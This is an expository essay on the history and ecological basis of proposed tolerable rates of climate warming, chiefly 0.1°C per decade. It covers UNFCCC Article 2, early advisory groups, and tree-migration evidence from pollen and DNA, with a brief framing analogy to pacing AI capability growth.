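# Tolerable rates of climate warming derived from ecosystem adaptation, and their lessons for pacing AI

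## Warming limits stated as a rate and as a level

A tolerable rate of warming is the fastest rise in the Earth's average temperature that forests and other ecosystems can keep up with without large losses. Between 1987 and the late 1990s, scientists and advisory bodies proposed holding global warming to such a rate, most often 0.1°C per decade. This is a rate target, which limits how fast something may change. Governments later settled on a level target, which limits the total change, and set it at 2°C above the pre-industrial temperature. Anyone who wants to pace AI development faces a similar choice between limiting how fast capability grows and limiting the capability a developer may reach without specified safeguards.

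### How far and how fast the Earth has warmed

Limits on the rate of warming and limits on its level both use global mean surface temperature. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, defines this as an average of air temperature just above land and sea ice and water temperature at the surface of the ice-free ocean. Climate scientists usually report how far this average is above its value in a reference period, so "1.4°C of warming" means 1.4°C warmer than that period.

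A level target therefore needs a starting point. "Pre-industrial" means the centuries before large-scale industry began, around 1750, but instrumental records of global temperature begin only in about 1850, so the IPCC uses the 1850–1900 average instead. Knutti, Rogelj and colleagues, in *A scientific critique of the two-degree climate change target*, call the baseline poorly defined and note that moving it has political consequences, because it changes how much of a country's past emissions count against that country. A rate target avoids the problem because warming per decade is the temperature at the end of a decade minus the temperature at the start, so any baseline cancels out.

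Natural variability makes the rate of warming hard to measure over short periods. According to Climate Change Tracker's *Progress of Global Climate Change 2025*, the observed global temperature fell from 1.5°C above the baseline in 2024 to 1.39°C in 2025. Unusually warm North Atlantic waters and El Niño, a recurring warm phase of the tropical Pacific, had raised the 2024 figure. A trend calculated from those two years alone would show cooling of more than 1°C per decade, even though the long-term trend is warming.

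Scientists deal with this by averaging over longer periods and by separating the human contribution from the rest. *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025* (Forster, Walsh and colleagues, 2026) first estimates how much of the warming human activity caused, then fits a straight line through the latest ten years of that estimate. It puts human-induced warming at 1.37°C in 2025, rising at 0.27°C per decade over 2016–2025, with a likely range for the rate of 0.2 to 0.4°C. The rate from a line through the observed temperatures is less steady, falling from 0.37°C per decade for 2010–2019 to 0.30°C for 2016–2025, while the human-induced rate rose only from 0.26 to 0.27°C.

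If the limit is 0.1°C per decade, a natural swing of 0.07°C per decade could push the world over it, or back under it, with no change in emissions. For this reason, Knutti and colleagues consider an upper bound on short-term rates problematic. They do not object to limits on longer-term trends, which they suggest may have received too little attention.

### One level, many paths

A limit on the level of warming doesn't limit how fast the warming happens. Leemans and Eickhout (2003), in *Analysing changes in ecosystems for different levels of climate change*, give the example of 2°C of warming. If it happens over 1,000 years, the rate is 0.02°C per decade, and most affected ecosystems can probably adapt. If it happens within 50 years, the rate is 0.4°C per decade, and most ecosystems will probably deteriorate rapidly.

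The arithmetic is exact, but the ecological judgement attached to the slow case is better supported than the one attached to the fast case. Studies of fossil pollen show that on most continents, over thousands of years, vegetation stayed close to what the climate allowed. For the fast case, Leemans and Eickhout mention that Europe went through more periods of rapid climate change than North America in the last 20,000 years and has fewer tree species, which rapid change could explain. This comparison is suggestive, but it covers only two continents and gives no threshold.

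Let T(t) be the warming above the baseline in year t. A level target L requires that T(t) never exceed L. A rate target r requires that T(t + 10) − T(t), the warming over any ten years, never exceed r. Under a rate target, warming by L takes at least L/r decades, so with a limit of 0.1°C per decade, 2°C of warming takes at least 200 years. But a rate target does not limit total warming. A world that warmed by 0.1°C per decade for five centuries would meet its rate target throughout and end up 5°C warmer.

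Each kind of limit thus rules out some warming that the other would allow, and a government could adopt both. In *Extreme weather*, a report for the conservation organisation WWF, Leemans and van Vliet asked for a ceiling of 1.5°C and a rate below 0.05°C per decade. At that rate, warming would take at least three centuries to reach 1.5°C.

A limit on warming by a fixed date sets both a level and an average rate. Leemans and Eickhout compared different amounts of warming in 2100 and treated them as different rates, which is reasonable for averages, since 2°C spread over the 110 years from 1990 to 2100 is about 0.18°C per decade. But an average can hide a period of faster warming. A century with 2°C of warming might warm steadily at 0.2°C per decade, or it might not warm at all for fifty years and then warm at 0.4°C per decade for the next fifty. The second path exceeds any rate limit below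 0.4°C per decade, although both end at the same temperature.

Plants and animals are exposed to local warming, which can be faster than the global average. Knutti and colleagues report that when the world is 2°C warmer on average, the yearly average in some places is up to 5°C warmer. Large-scale patterns of warming grow roughly in proportion to the global average, so a global rate of 0.1°C per decade would mean about 0.25°C per decade in the places that warm fastest.

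### How species adjust without human help

Whether a rate of warming is tolerable depends on how species can respond to it. Natural adaptation is the adjustment of species and ecosystems without human help, so it excludes, for example, foresters planting seed from the south further north. Without such help, a species can tolerate the new conditions where it lives, evolve to suit them, or migrate to places where conditions now suit it.

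Tolerance is the quickest of these, because it needs no new generation. Many organisms can survive somewhat outside their ideal conditions, and some change their habits. Leemans and Eickhout describe research by Both and Visser on two birds in the Netherlands, the great tit and the flycatcher. Over twenty years, both species began laying eggs earlier. The great tit, which stays for the winter, coped. The flycatcher winters in Africa and times its departure by day length, which warming does not affect, so it kept arriving at the same time. It now starts laying as soon as it arrives, without the rest it needs, and breeds less successfully.

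Individuals in a population differ in how well they tolerate heat or drought. Where those differences are heritable, the better-suited individuals leave more offspring and their traits spread through the population. This evolution happens over generations, so its speed in years depends on how long a generation lasts. An annual plant has about a hundred generations in a century, while a tree that first bears seed at thirty has about three.

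A plant species migrates when its seeds take root beyond the edge of its present range and grow into plants that produce seed of their own, while at the other edge the old plants die without successors. Dutch lichens migrate quickly, spreading wherever conditions become suitable. Monitoring records show northern species slowly disappearing from the Netherlands since 1995, while subtropical species, and even a few tropical ones, arrived that nobody had recorded there before. Most plants and animals disperse much more slowly, need more specific conditions, and need free ground to settle on.

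Trees do badly on nearly all of this except tolerance. They live long and reproduce late, which slows evolution, and they migrate slowly because seedlings must mature before they can spread the species further. Established trees can survive after the local climate has become unsuitable for them, so a forest may look healthy while the gap grows between the climate it is suited to and the climate it has. Biologists call this gap an adaptation lag.

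Forests were also a practical test case because pollen preserved in lake mud and peat lets researchers reconstruct where trees grew thousands of years ago, and few other organisms have left such a record. The areas at stake were also very large. A 1985 study by Emanuel and colleagues concluded that a doubling of carbon dioxide would change about 45% of the world's ecosystems. IPCC's *The Regional Impacts of Climate Change* later reported that about a third of the existing forest area would likely undergo major changes in vegetation type, with the share ranging from a seventh to two-thirds depending on the region.

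Those estimates compare settled states before and after the climate changes. They show which vegetation would suit the new climate, but not whether it could get there in time. Leemans and Eickhout point out that vegetation declines within weeks to years, while succession, the gradual replacement of one plant community by another, takes decades to millennia. When the climate changes slowly, new trees can grow up as the old ones die, but when it changes fast, the old forest can die well before a new one can replace it. Fast-spreading generalists, including weeds, then take over the ground at the expense of slow-growing and rare species.

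Forests are still an imperfect yardstick, because a rate slow enough for trees may be too fast for species with other constraints, as the flycatcher shows. The pollen record also has limits. Leemans and Eickhout warn that evidence from slower, ancient changes could well be irrelevant to how vegetation will respond to rapid warming over the next few centuries.

### Article 2 of the climate convention

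Governments wrote both a level and a speed into international law with the United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC), the treaty under which climate negotiations still take place. They signed it in Rio de Janeiro in June 1992, and it entered into force in March 1994. By the end of 2006, 189 countries had ratified it (IPCC, 2007).

Article 2 in the UNFCCC's *Full Text of the Convention* sets out the treaty's objective in two sentences. The first gives the parties' aim as "stabilization of greenhouse gas concentrations in the atmosphere" at a level "that would prevent ...". Under the second, the parties should reach that level "within a time-frame sufficient to allow ecosystems to adapt naturally to climate change". The time-frame must also keep food production out of danger and let economic development "proceed in a sustainable manner".

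The level in Article 2 is a concentration of greenhouse gases, not a temperature. This affects the time-frame clause because temperature keeps changing for many decades after concentrations stop rising, as Knutti and colleagues point out, so ecosystems would still be adjusting after the parties had met the objective. The clause also limits the rate of warming only in combination with the level, because the rate is the total change divided by the time available. Fifty years is a short time to adapt to 2°C of warming but a comfortable one for 0.1°C.

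On a natural reading, the three conditions can also conflict. Ecosystems and farms need the climate to change slowly. The condition on economic development can support slow warming too, but a government could equally cite it as a reason to cut emissions slowly, which would speed up warming.

Knutti and colleagues observe that Article 2 neither specifies a concentration nor explains how to judge what is "dangerous". Its time-frame clause also gives no number of years and does not identify the ecosystems that must be able to adapt. The definitions in Article 1 of the United Nations text help only a little. They include significant harm to the "composition, resilience or productivity" of ecosystems among the adverse effects of climate change, but migration changes the composition of every ecosystem it reaches. If oaks replace pines over two centuries, one reader could call that natural adaptation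 and another damage.

Leemans and Eickhout describe a criterion based on the rate of warming as "unambiguously linked" to the Convention's objective. The two are linked, but the wording is looser than "unambiguously" suggests. Their own paraphrase has governments stabilising concentrations at a level to which ecosystems can adapt, whereas the Convention mentions ecosystems in its sentence about the time allowed for reaching that level. The European Union's decision on the Convention kept the time-frame but put it in the same sentence as the level, making both part of a single aim.

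The treaty thus left others to supply numbers for the level and the rate. The IPCC later developed a framework called "reasons for concern", which groups the risks of warming to help governments judge what level of climate change may be dangerous in the sense of Article 2. The framework's definition does not mention a rate. Proposals for a rate were already circulating before the treaty existed, with a figure of 0.1°C per decade derived from the behaviour of forests. Governments later adopted a number only for the level, although the treaty they had signed included both a level and a time-frame.

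## How 0.1°C per decade was proposed between 1987 and 1991

In the five years before governments signed the climate convention, a small circle of scientists and officials proposed limiting warming to 0.1°C per decade. They reasoned that forests and other ecosystems need time to adjust. It is much harder to establish why they chose 0.1°C per decade rather than half or twice that rate.

### The 1987 workshops

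In October 1985, scientists from 29 countries met in Villach, Austria, and agreed that human-caused climate change was a near-term threat. The World Meteorological Organization, the UN's environment programme and the International Council of Scientific Unions sponsored the meeting. According to WordDisk's *Advisory Group on Greenhouse Gases*, they followed it up in 1986 by creating the seven-member Advisory Group on Greenhouse Gases (AGGG). Its members included the Swedish meteorologist Bert Bolin, who later became the first chairman of the IPCC.

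The Beijer Institute, an environmental research institute in Stockholm, organised two more workshops in 1987, one in Villach from 28 September to 2 October and one in Bellagio, Italy, from 9 to 13 November. *Developing policies for responding to climatic change* (Jaeger and Clark, 1988), a 53-page report published by the World Meteorological Organization, summarised the discussions and recommendations.

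The 1985 meeting had mainly established how greenhouse gases might affect the climate. In 1987 the participants discussed how governments could respond. They recommended more efficient energy use, energy sources other than fossil fuels, less deforestation, limits on greenhouse gases other than carbon dioxide, and planning for sea-level rise. They also saw a need for a global convention.

Proposing a limit on the rate of warming was part of this turn towards policy. Governments need a benchmark to decide how far to cut emissions, and a tolerable rate of warming would provide one. The figure of 0.1°C per decade dates from these discussions, as does the argument that slow-moving ecosystems could not keep up with faster warming.

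A summary of workshop discussions records what a group agreed, with little room for the reasoning behind it. *Developing policies for responding to climatic change* (Oppenheimer, 1989), an editorial about the workshop report, cites research on the share of emissions that stays in the air, ways to control the greenhouse effect and gases trapped in ancient ice, but no study of how fast ecosystems adapt. The editorial is only four pages long, so this omission is weak evidence that the participants relied on their own judgement.

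### From experts to parliaments and ministers

In 1987 the West German parliament, the Bundestag, set up an Enquete Commission on protecting the Earth's atmosphere. An Enquete Commission is an inquiry in which outside experts sit alongside members of parliament. *Die Entstehung der internationalen Klimapolitik bis zum Erdgipfel* (2023), a German account of early climate politics, explains the country's interest partly by its position in the Cold War. West Germany depended on the United States for its security and was looking for a civilian field in which it could lead, at least within Europe.

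The Commission wrote three reports, on the ozone layer, tropical forests and the greenhouse effect. Its first task, according to a report published by the Deutscher Bundestag (1994), was to review international climate research and the possible effects of climate change on natural ecosystems. Given that task, the Commission was more likely to adopt a tolerable rate from climate scientists than to work one out itself. Vellinga and Swart (1991), who promoted the rate abroad, cited the Commission's 1989 volume *Protecting the Earth's Atmosphere* when they proposed their own strategy in *The greenhouse marathon*.

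*Targets for climatic change*, a chapter by Swart and de Boois, also appeared in 1989, in a volume from the United Nations Environment Programme and the Beijer Institute. That year, Florentin Krause, Wilfrid Bach and Jonathan Koomey argued for limits on warming in *Energy Policy in the Greenhouse*, which studied what such limits would mean for fossil fuel use. Vellinga and Swart did not cite that study in 1991, so it is unclear how much it contributed to the spread of the 0.1°C figure.

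In November 1989, ministers meeting in the Dutch town of Noordwijk adopted a declaration on climate change. As quoted in *The greenhouse marathon*, it called for bringing greenhouse gas emissions to a level "consistent with the natural capacity of the planet". It also set three conditions on the time allowed for this, concerning ecosystems, food production and economic development. Article 2 of the climate convention repeated them in the same order two and a half years later.

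The convention's negotiators changed the first part more, replacing the "natural capacity of the planet" with the aim of preventing dangerous interference with the climate. Oppenheimer and Petsonk, in *Article 2 of the UNFCCC*, describe the article's scientific, legal, economic and political history as intertwined, and the time-frame clause is a good example. Scientists had suggested limiting the speed of warming in 1987, ministers expressed the idea without a number in 1989, and the AGGG agreed on a number in 1990.

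### The Advisory Group's targets

*Targets and indicators of climatic change* (Rijsberman and Swart, eds., 1990) presented the results of the AGGG's second working group. The Stockholm Environment Institute, which had grown out of the Beijer Institute, published the book in December 1990. The group proposed a rate target of 0.1°C per decade and two alternative level targets, 1°C and 2°C above the pre-industrial temperature. It also set targets for sea level and greenhouse gas concentrations.

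The two temperature levels stood for different degrees of risk. Informed Comment (2022) describes 2°C as the point beyond which scientists in 1990 expected the risk of unpredictable and extensive damage to rise rapidly. The choice between the levels also changes how long the rate target matters. By 1990 the world had warmed by 0.3 to 0.6°C over a century. At 0.1°C per decade, it would have taken another 40 to 70 years to reach 1°C, after which the level target would have allowed no further warming at all. Reaching 2°C would have taken 140 to 170 years. (This is a later calculation, and it treats the warming of the previous hundred years as all the warming since pre-industrial times.)

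The working group met at a review workshop in Rotterdam from 25 to 27 April 1990. The authors and several additional reviewers discussed the draft contributions and examined the results, agreed on which indicators and targets to recommend, and wrote the executive summary. The authors then revised their contributions, and the editors made them consistent with one another.

This procedure had two strengths: people who had not written the drafts could challenge them, and all the participants had to accept the targets. But they may have accepted the same number for different reasons. They also fixed the targets in April, before the supporting chapters were finished, so later edits to the chapters may reflect the targets rather than the reasoning that led to them.

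The group did not claim great precision. It warned that estimates at the time relied on simple linear extrapolation, although the climate is a dynamic system that can produce surprises, and it thought that anyone setting targets should allow for this extra risk. It recommended acting on the targets despite the scientific uncertainty, and reviewing and adjusting them periodically. On this view, 0.1°C per decade was a provisional starting point for governments, and better evidence might have raised or lowered it.

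The Stockholm Environment Institute lists the book as one of four reports it offered as supporting material to the IPCC, which was by then replacing the AGGG. The institute now promotes the book as the key source of the 2°C target. In its description of the book, the institute mentions the need for indicators of both the rate and the extent of climate change, but gives no figure for the rate.

### The greenhouse marathon

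Pier Vellinga and Rob Swart presented their strategy at the Second World Climate Conference in Geneva in 1990 and published it the next year as a guest editorial in the journal *Climatic Change*. They compared limiting climate change to a marathon that would take more than forty years, and thought it needed a goal, a route and a good start. They took the goal from the Noordwijk declaration. It was a political aim, that ecosystems should be able to adapt naturally, so they then needed numbers to measure whether the world was meeting it.

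They expressed those numbers as a traffic light. According to Tschakert (2015), its bands depended on the temperature rise per decade and the accompanying sea-level rise. Green meant limited risk and damage, and amber meant extensive damage. In the worst band, societies could suffer serious disruption and the climate might pass tipping points, where a small further change sets off a large one.

Tschakert dates the first target-based approaches to climate policy to 1991, which is slightly late, since the AGGG reported in 1990. The traffic light added a way to show that risk increases gradually. With a single limit of 0.1°C per decade, a government might treat 0.09 as safe and 0.11 as a disaster. Coloured bands make it easier to see that both are close to the same boundary and that 0.3 is much worse than either. However, using three bands means justifying two boundaries instead of one.

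Vellinga and Swart's six-page editorial cited seven works: the AGGG's report, the Enquete Commission's volume, the Noordwijk declaration, the IPCC's scientific assessment, an earlier version of the editorial, one work on emissions scenarios and one on ways to reduce emissions. It cited no ecological study directly, so a reader who wanted the biological evidence for a tolerable rate would have had to look for it in the reports.

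Swart had also co-edited the AGGG's report and co-written the 1989 chapter on targets. The Beijer Institute had organised the 1987 workshops and helped to publish the volume containing that chapter, and its successor published the AGGG's report. The documents supporting 0.1°C per decade involved so many of the same people and institutions that their agreement adds little evidence for the figure beyond the judgement of those who first proposed it.

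### The limit beside the IPCC's 1990 projections

The IPCC published its first assessment in the same year as the AGGG's targets. Its main scenario, called business as usual, assumed that governments would take few or no steps to limit emissions. The Second World Climate Conference's *Final Conference Statement* explains that under this scenario energy use would grow, people would keep clearing tropical forests, and coal and other fossil fuels would remain the main source of energy.

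IPCC's *Policymakers Summary* projected warming of about 0.3°C per decade over the next century under business as usual, with an uncertainty range of 0.2 to 0.5°C. This would be faster than any warming in the past 10,000 years. The other three scenarios assumed increasingly strict controls on emissions. The table compares all four with the AGGG's limit of 0.1°C per decade and with limits of 0.05°C and 0.2°C. Leemans and van Vliet later called for the 0.05°C limit, and Germany's advisory council on global change adopted the 0.2°C limit in the 1990s.

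| IPCC scenario (1990) | Projected warming per decade | Limit of 0.05°C | Limit of 0.1°C | Limit of 0.2°C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | about 0.3°C | exceeds | exceeds | exceeds |
| B, some controls | about 0.2°C | exceeds | exceeds | close to the limit |
| C, stricter controls | just above 0.1°C | exceeds | slightly exceeds | within |
| D, strictest controls | about 0.1°C | exceeds | close to the limit | within |

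The central estimate for business as usual exceeds all three limits, and even the bottom of its uncertainty range is twice the AGGG's limit. A government deciding in 1990 whether to control emissions at all therefore didn't need to know whether the right figure was 0.05, 0.1 or 0.2°C. But the figure mattered a great deal for deciding how strict the controls should be. With a limit of 0.2°C, scenario C would have been acceptable. With 0.1°C, only the strictest scenario came close, and with 0.05°C, none of the IPCC's scenarios was strict enough.

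The business-as-usual projection has been fairly accurate. Forster and colleagues estimate that human-induced warming was 0.27°C per decade for 2016–2025, just below the projection's central value and almost three times the AGGG's limit.

The IPCC also supported the ecological concern behind the limit without adopting a number for it. It expected rapid climate change to benefit some species, while others would be unable to migrate or adapt fast enough and might become extinct. It also said that if large forests could not adjust quickly enough, ecosystems on land could release more carbon dioxide and cause further warming. A rate limit that protected forests would then also help prevent this extra warming.

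### Where the figure could have come from

Leemans and Eickhout wrote in 2003 that Vellinga and Swart had set the threshold "arbitrarily". No calculation leading to 0.1°C per decade has been found, but the evidence that none was made is indirect, and there may be one in the workshop papers, the AGGG's chapters, the Enquete Commission's volumes or the work of Krause, Bach and Koomey. One way to test the claim is to calculate a figure from the evidence available at the time. The calculations below are reconstructions, and none of the original authors is known to have made them.

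One possible basis for the limit is the past rate of climate change. Warming of 0.3 to 0.6°C over the century to 1990 comes to 0.03 to 0.06°C per decade, so a limit of 0.1°C per decade would have allowed roughly two to three times the recent average. The climatologist Stephen Schneider warned in 1989 that warming might proceed ten to fifty times faster than typical natural rates. If he had in mind roughly the IPCC's 0.3°C per decade, those natural rates would be about 0.006 to 0.03°C per decade. A limit taken directly from average past rates would therefore have been well below 0.1°C per decade. Past rates also don't show the limit of what ecosystems can survive, because a forest that coped with slow warming might have coped with faster warming too.

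Tree migration offers a more direct test, and an expert group working for the Commonwealth had nearly all the numbers for it by about 1989. In *The Ecological, Economic and Social Impacts of Climate Change*, the group estimated that mid-latitude vegetation would have to move 100 to 150 km towards the pole to offset 1°C of warming. It put the fastest past spread of trees at 2 km a year, or 80 km in 40 years, and concluded that trees could not keep up with 1°C of warming over 40 years. That rate, 0.25°C per decade, was at the low end of the projections the group used.

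The group did not calculate a maximum rate of warming, but the same numbers give one. The fastest warming a species can follow is the distance it can migrate per decade divided by the distance it must move per degree of warming. At 20 km per decade and 100 to 150 km per degree, that is 0.13 to 0.2°C per decade. Getting 0.1°C per decade would require assuming that trees spread at 1 to 1.5 km a year.

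This is close enough to make 0.1°C look reasonable, and accounting for faster warming on land brings it closer. The IPCC noted in 1990 that land warms faster than the ocean, so forests experience more warming than the global average. If forests warmed 1.5 times as fast as that average, the tolerable global rate would fall to between 0.09 and 0.13°C per decade. But other defensible assumptions give very different rates. The Commonwealth group's 2 km a year was a maximum, even for trees with light, wind-carried seeds. A tree that spread at a tenth of that speed could keep up with only 0.013 to 0.02°C of warming per decade, and the group pointed out that seas, mountains and deserts would stop some species altogether.

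Species can also escape warming by moving uphill, where it is cooler. The Commonwealth group estimated that climbing 150 metres offsets 1°C of warming, the same as moving 100 to 150 km towards the pole. At 0.1°C per decade, a species on a slope would need to climb only 15 metres in ten years. The group reported that more than 60% of nearly 3,000 large protected areas had a height range of over 300 metres, enough in principle for 2°C of warming, but few extended the 200 to 300 km that the same warming would require on flat land. The tolerable rate could therefore be many times higher for a mountain reserve than for one on a plain.

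Choosing a different ecosystem could change the answer just as much. The Commonwealth group cited evidence that mangroves could adapt to a sea-level rise of up to 8 cm per century, but perhaps no faster. The IPCC estimated that the sea had risen by 10 to 20 cm over the previous century, and projected about 6 cm per decade under business as usual. If the participants in Rotterdam had based their sea-level limit on mangroves, the rise over the previous century would already have exceeded it.

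The rate might also have been chosen partly because it looked achievable, since the IPCC's strictest scenario projected warming of about 0.1°C per decade. If the rate dates from the 1987 workshops, that scenario cannot explain its origin, because the IPCC did not exist until 1988. The scenario could still help to explain why the rate lasted, as a limit that no scenario could meet would have been less useful to negotiators. Being a round number probably helped too. A rate of 0.1°C per decade equals 1°C per century, which is easy to remember and matches the lower of the AGGG's two levels. It has only one significant figure, which suggests that the people who chose it were aiming for an order of magnitude.

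"Arbitrarily" is thus a fair description of the exact value, but a harsh one for the whole proposal. The experts had a reason to limit the rate, and the tree data of the time support a limit between a few hundredths and two tenths of a degree per decade, depending on the species. Those data don't identify 0.1°C as a point where damage begins. The word is also a little unfair to Vellinga and Swart, who adopted a figure that the AGGG had already agreed, although Swart had a part in the AGGG's work too. The Commonwealth group was more open about the gap in knowledge. It quoted the British diplomat Crispin Tickell, who had said in 1988 that the rate of change was "the key question we are least able to answer".

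## How fast species can migrate or evolve

The experts who proposed 0.1°C per decade are not known to have calculated it, but ecologists have measured most of the quantities such a calculation would need. It would give a critical rate, the fastest steady warming at which a species' adaptation lag stays bounded. Above that rate, the lag keeps widening until the warming stops or the species dies out.

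A critical rate can be calculated for a species that migrates or for one that stays in place and evolves. Both calculations below are later reconstructions from published numbers and a published model.

### The critical rate for migration

For a migrating species, the critical rate is its migration rate divided by the distance between places whose average temperatures differ by 1°C.

Fossil pollen suggests that the fastest trees spread by about 100 km per century after the last ice age. Dividing that rate by the Commonwealth expert group's distance of 100 to 150 km per degree of warming gives 0.67 to 1°C per century, or roughly 0.07 to 0.1°C per decade. The AGGG proposed the top of that range as its limit. The Commonwealth group's numbers gave a higher limit because its maximum rate for trees was twice as fast.

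On a plain, a tree that spreads by only 10 km per century could keep up with warming of 0.007 to 0.01°C per decade. At the present rate of 0.27°C per decade, a given temperature shifts 27 to 40 km every ten years, while the tree would spread 1 km.

The distance per degree is the less disputed of the two inputs. The IPCC's *Climate Change* (1990), the impacts volume of its first assessment, gave 300 km as a reasonable minimum shift for 3°C of warming, or 100 km per degree. It also cited an estimate that 3°C would move the southern limit of the loblolly pine, an American timber tree, about 350 km north.

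Some estimates in the same volume are much larger. Along a line through north-eastern Europe, 2°C of global warming would move the climate zone of conifer forests by 220 km and that of mixed forests by 550 km. Along a line through North America, zones would move by about 5° of latitude, or 555 km. These shifts equal 110 to 280 km per degree of warming, and they are probably this large in part because land at those latitudes warms faster than the global average. At 280 km per degree, even a tree that spread by 100 km per century could keep up with only 0.04°C of global warming per decade. The range of 100 to 150 km is therefore a fairly generous assumption.

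### Mountains and plains

Species on a mountain can move a much shorter distance to offset each degree of warming. If temperature falls by 1°C for every 150 metres of climb, a species on a slope that rises 1 metre for every 10 metres travelled can offset 1°C of warming by moving 1.5 km. A species that spreads by 10 km per century could then keep up with warming of almost 0.7°C per decade, at least 60 times the rate it could keep up with on a plain.

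A species can move uphill to escape warming only until it reaches the summit. If the summit were 300 metres above its present range, the species would reach it after 2°C of warming, or in about thirty years if warming were that fast. Its habitat would also shrink as it climbed, because mountains narrow towards the top. The IPCC cited Mexico's alpine grasslands, which survive only on the highest volcanic peaks, above 4,000 metres, and would be drastically reduced by an upward shift of 200 metres. In Central and South America, vegetation zones have risen by 1,000 to 1,500 metres since the coldest part of the last ice age, and some alpine plants disappeared from mountains where they had once lived. For species near a summit, a limit on total warming offers more protection than a limit on its rate.

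Ecologists use a measure called climate velocity, the speed at which a given temperature moves across the ground. It equals the warming per year divided by the change in temperature per kilometre, which depends on the shape of the land. Scientific American's *Velocity of Climate Change Varies from Mountain to Marsh* reports that Scott Loarie, of the Carnegie Institution, and his colleagues calculated it worldwide in 2009 from projections of future temperature. They found that local climates would move by 0.42 km a year on average, but by more than 1 km a year in 28.8% of the world's biomes, which are areas with similar climatic conditions.

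Flooded grasslands had the highest velocity, at 1.26 km a year, and mangroves and deserts also ranked high. Loarie's team then compared these velocities with the sizes of the world's protected areas and found that only 8% of the areas would keep today's climate within their borders for more than a century.

The average of 0.42 km a year is about a seventh of the 3 km a year that temperatures would move with warming of 0.3°C per decade and 100 km per degree. It is lower because Loarie's team measured how temperature changes over short distances, so every hill counts as a possible refuge, whereas 100 km per degree applies to flat land. If the team's projections had the land warming by about 0.3°C per decade, their average implies only 14 km per degree. A tree that spreads by 10 km per century could then keep up with warming of 0.07°C per decade, close to the AGGG's limit.

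Nearby hills don't make the limit safe for most forests. The nearest hill may be too small to hold a viable population or have the wrong soil, and a species that reaches the top may have no higher ground left to move to. Climate velocity based on temperature also leaves out rainfall, which often determines where trees can grow. Still, the estimated tolerable rate depends on how finely one maps the land, even for a single species with a known migration rate.

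### How fast trees spread after the ice age

Most estimates of tree migration come from pollen in lake mud. Researchers date the layers of mud and count the pollen from each tree species in them. They do this at many lakes, map where a species was present at each date, and measure how far the edge of its range moved between dates. Contemplative Mammoth's *How fast can trees migrate* (2013), a blog post about this research, credits much of the early work to Margaret Davis and Tom Webb. Their maps showed that each tree species moved at its own speed and by its own route.

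In 1989, Davis applied this evidence to future warming. She had studied two trees in the Great Lakes region: beech, whose seeds travel with animals, and hemlock, whose seeds travel on the wind. Both had spread north at an average of 20 to 25 km per century. Hemlock colonised 50,000 square kilometres of northern Michigan in about a thousand years. Beech took about as long to get from Michigan to Wisconsin, either across Lake Michigan or around its southern end.

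Davis estimated that trees would need to move 100 km for each degree of warming, or about 300 km over the next century. That was more than ten times as fast as beech and hemlock had moved. By her figures, the critical rate for the two species is 0.02 to 0.025°C per decade, about a quarter of the AGGG's limit. *How fast can trees migrate?* (Roberts, 1989), a news article in *Science*, reported Davis's prediction that southern forests would go first and that many common trees would disappear from much of the United States over the next century or so.

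Other pollen studies found faster movement. *Reid's Paradox of Rapid Plant Migration* (Clark, Fastie and colleagues, 1998) gives a range of 150 to 500 metres a year across Europe and North America, or 15 to 50 km per century, based partly on Brian Huntley and John Birks's 1983 atlas of European pollen. Trees moved fastest early in the present warm period and later slowed down. Wider surveys of the pollen evidence give 100 to 1,000 metres a year, and only the top of that range reaches 100 km per century.

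According to Contemplative Mammoth, most trees seem to have kept up with the climate as the ice retreated. If so, the climate set their speed and they might have been able to migrate faster, so a critical rate based on pollen could be too low.

Huntley's *How plants respond to climate change* (1991) concludes that the fastest trees were already moving at close to the highest speed possible for such long-lived, rooted organisms. It also puts forecast warming at 10 to 100 times the rate at the end of the last ice age, so even trees that had moved at half their potential speed would fall far behind.

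### Reid's paradox

Another problem is that the speeds in the pollen record seem too high for plants that drop most of their seeds nearby. In 1899, the British botanist Clement Reid considered how oaks had returned to northern Britain after the cold had driven them out. He estimated that they had to travel about 600 miles, which would have taken something like a million years without outside help. They did it in roughly 10,000 years, a puzzle known as Reid's paradox.

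In 1951, the ecologist J. G. Skellam expressed the puzzle mathematically. He treated the spread of oaks as diffusion, in which a population advances by many small steps of similar size. After n generations, its edge has moved a distance

X = D × n × √(ln R₀)

where D is the typical distance a seed travels and R₀ is the number of offspring per tree. Skellam generously assumed ten million offspring per oak. For the oaks to cover 1,000 km in 300 generations, their seeds would still have had to travel more than 800 metres on average, whereas most acorns land barely beyond the edge of the parent tree's crown. Like Reid, Skellam concluded that birds must have helped.

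Clark and colleagues show how a few seeds that travel unusually far could solve the problem. Suppose that nearly all seeds fall close to the parent, but a bird or a storm occasionally carries one several kilometres. These seeds hardly change the average distance travelled, but each can found a colony far ahead of the main forest. The colony produces its own seeds, and the main population eventually catches up with it. In models with enough of these long journeys, the spread accelerates instead of settling at a constant speed.

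This explanation undermines the idea that each species has a fixed maximum migration rate, and Clark and colleagues point out that such a maximum may not exist. If rare events control the spread, the same species could advance at very different speeds under the same conditions, and the pollen record preserves only one outcome. Any critical rate based on past migration is then an estimate of what is likely, not a biological limit.

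### Genetic evidence for slower migration

Another possible solution to Reid's paradox is that the trees had less far to go. Pollen records can miss small, scattered populations, because a few trees leave too little pollen in the mud to stand out. If such populations survived the ice age close to the ice, later increases in pollen would reflect their growth rather than the arrival of trees from far to the south.

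McLachlan, Clark and Manos (2005), in *Molecular Indicators of Tree Migration Capacity Under Rapid Climate Change*, tested this with two tree species from eastern North America. They collected leaves and buds from 130 red maples and 122 American beeches across the species' present ranges and sequenced about 1,500 letters of DNA from each tree's chloroplasts, where photosynthesis takes place. In most flowering plants, chloroplast DNA comes only from the mother, so it travels with seeds and not with pollen. Because it also changes very slowly, trees that share a variant today probably descend from the same ice-age population, and a map of the variants shows which way their ancestors moved.

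The team found 20 variants in red maple and 17 in beech. Most of the red maples now growing on once-glaciated land belonged to lineages centred on the Appalachian Mountains and nearby plateaus. Most would have carried southern variants if the trees had come from the far south, as the pollen maps suggested. Small populations may have survived within 500 km of the ice sheet. Both species had also kept almost half of their variants in the northernmost part of their ranges, although species tend to lose variants during a long migration.

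With starting points closer to the ice, the two species could have spread as slowly as 80 to 90 metres a year, less than half the 172 to 214 metres estimated from pollen maps. That lowers their critical rate to between 0.005 and 0.009°C per decade. The lower speed also fits better with what is known about living trees. For red maple, it requires about a thousand offspring per adult, which McLachlan and colleagues consider possibly too high but much more realistic than the roughly 100,000 needed for the faster pollen estimates.

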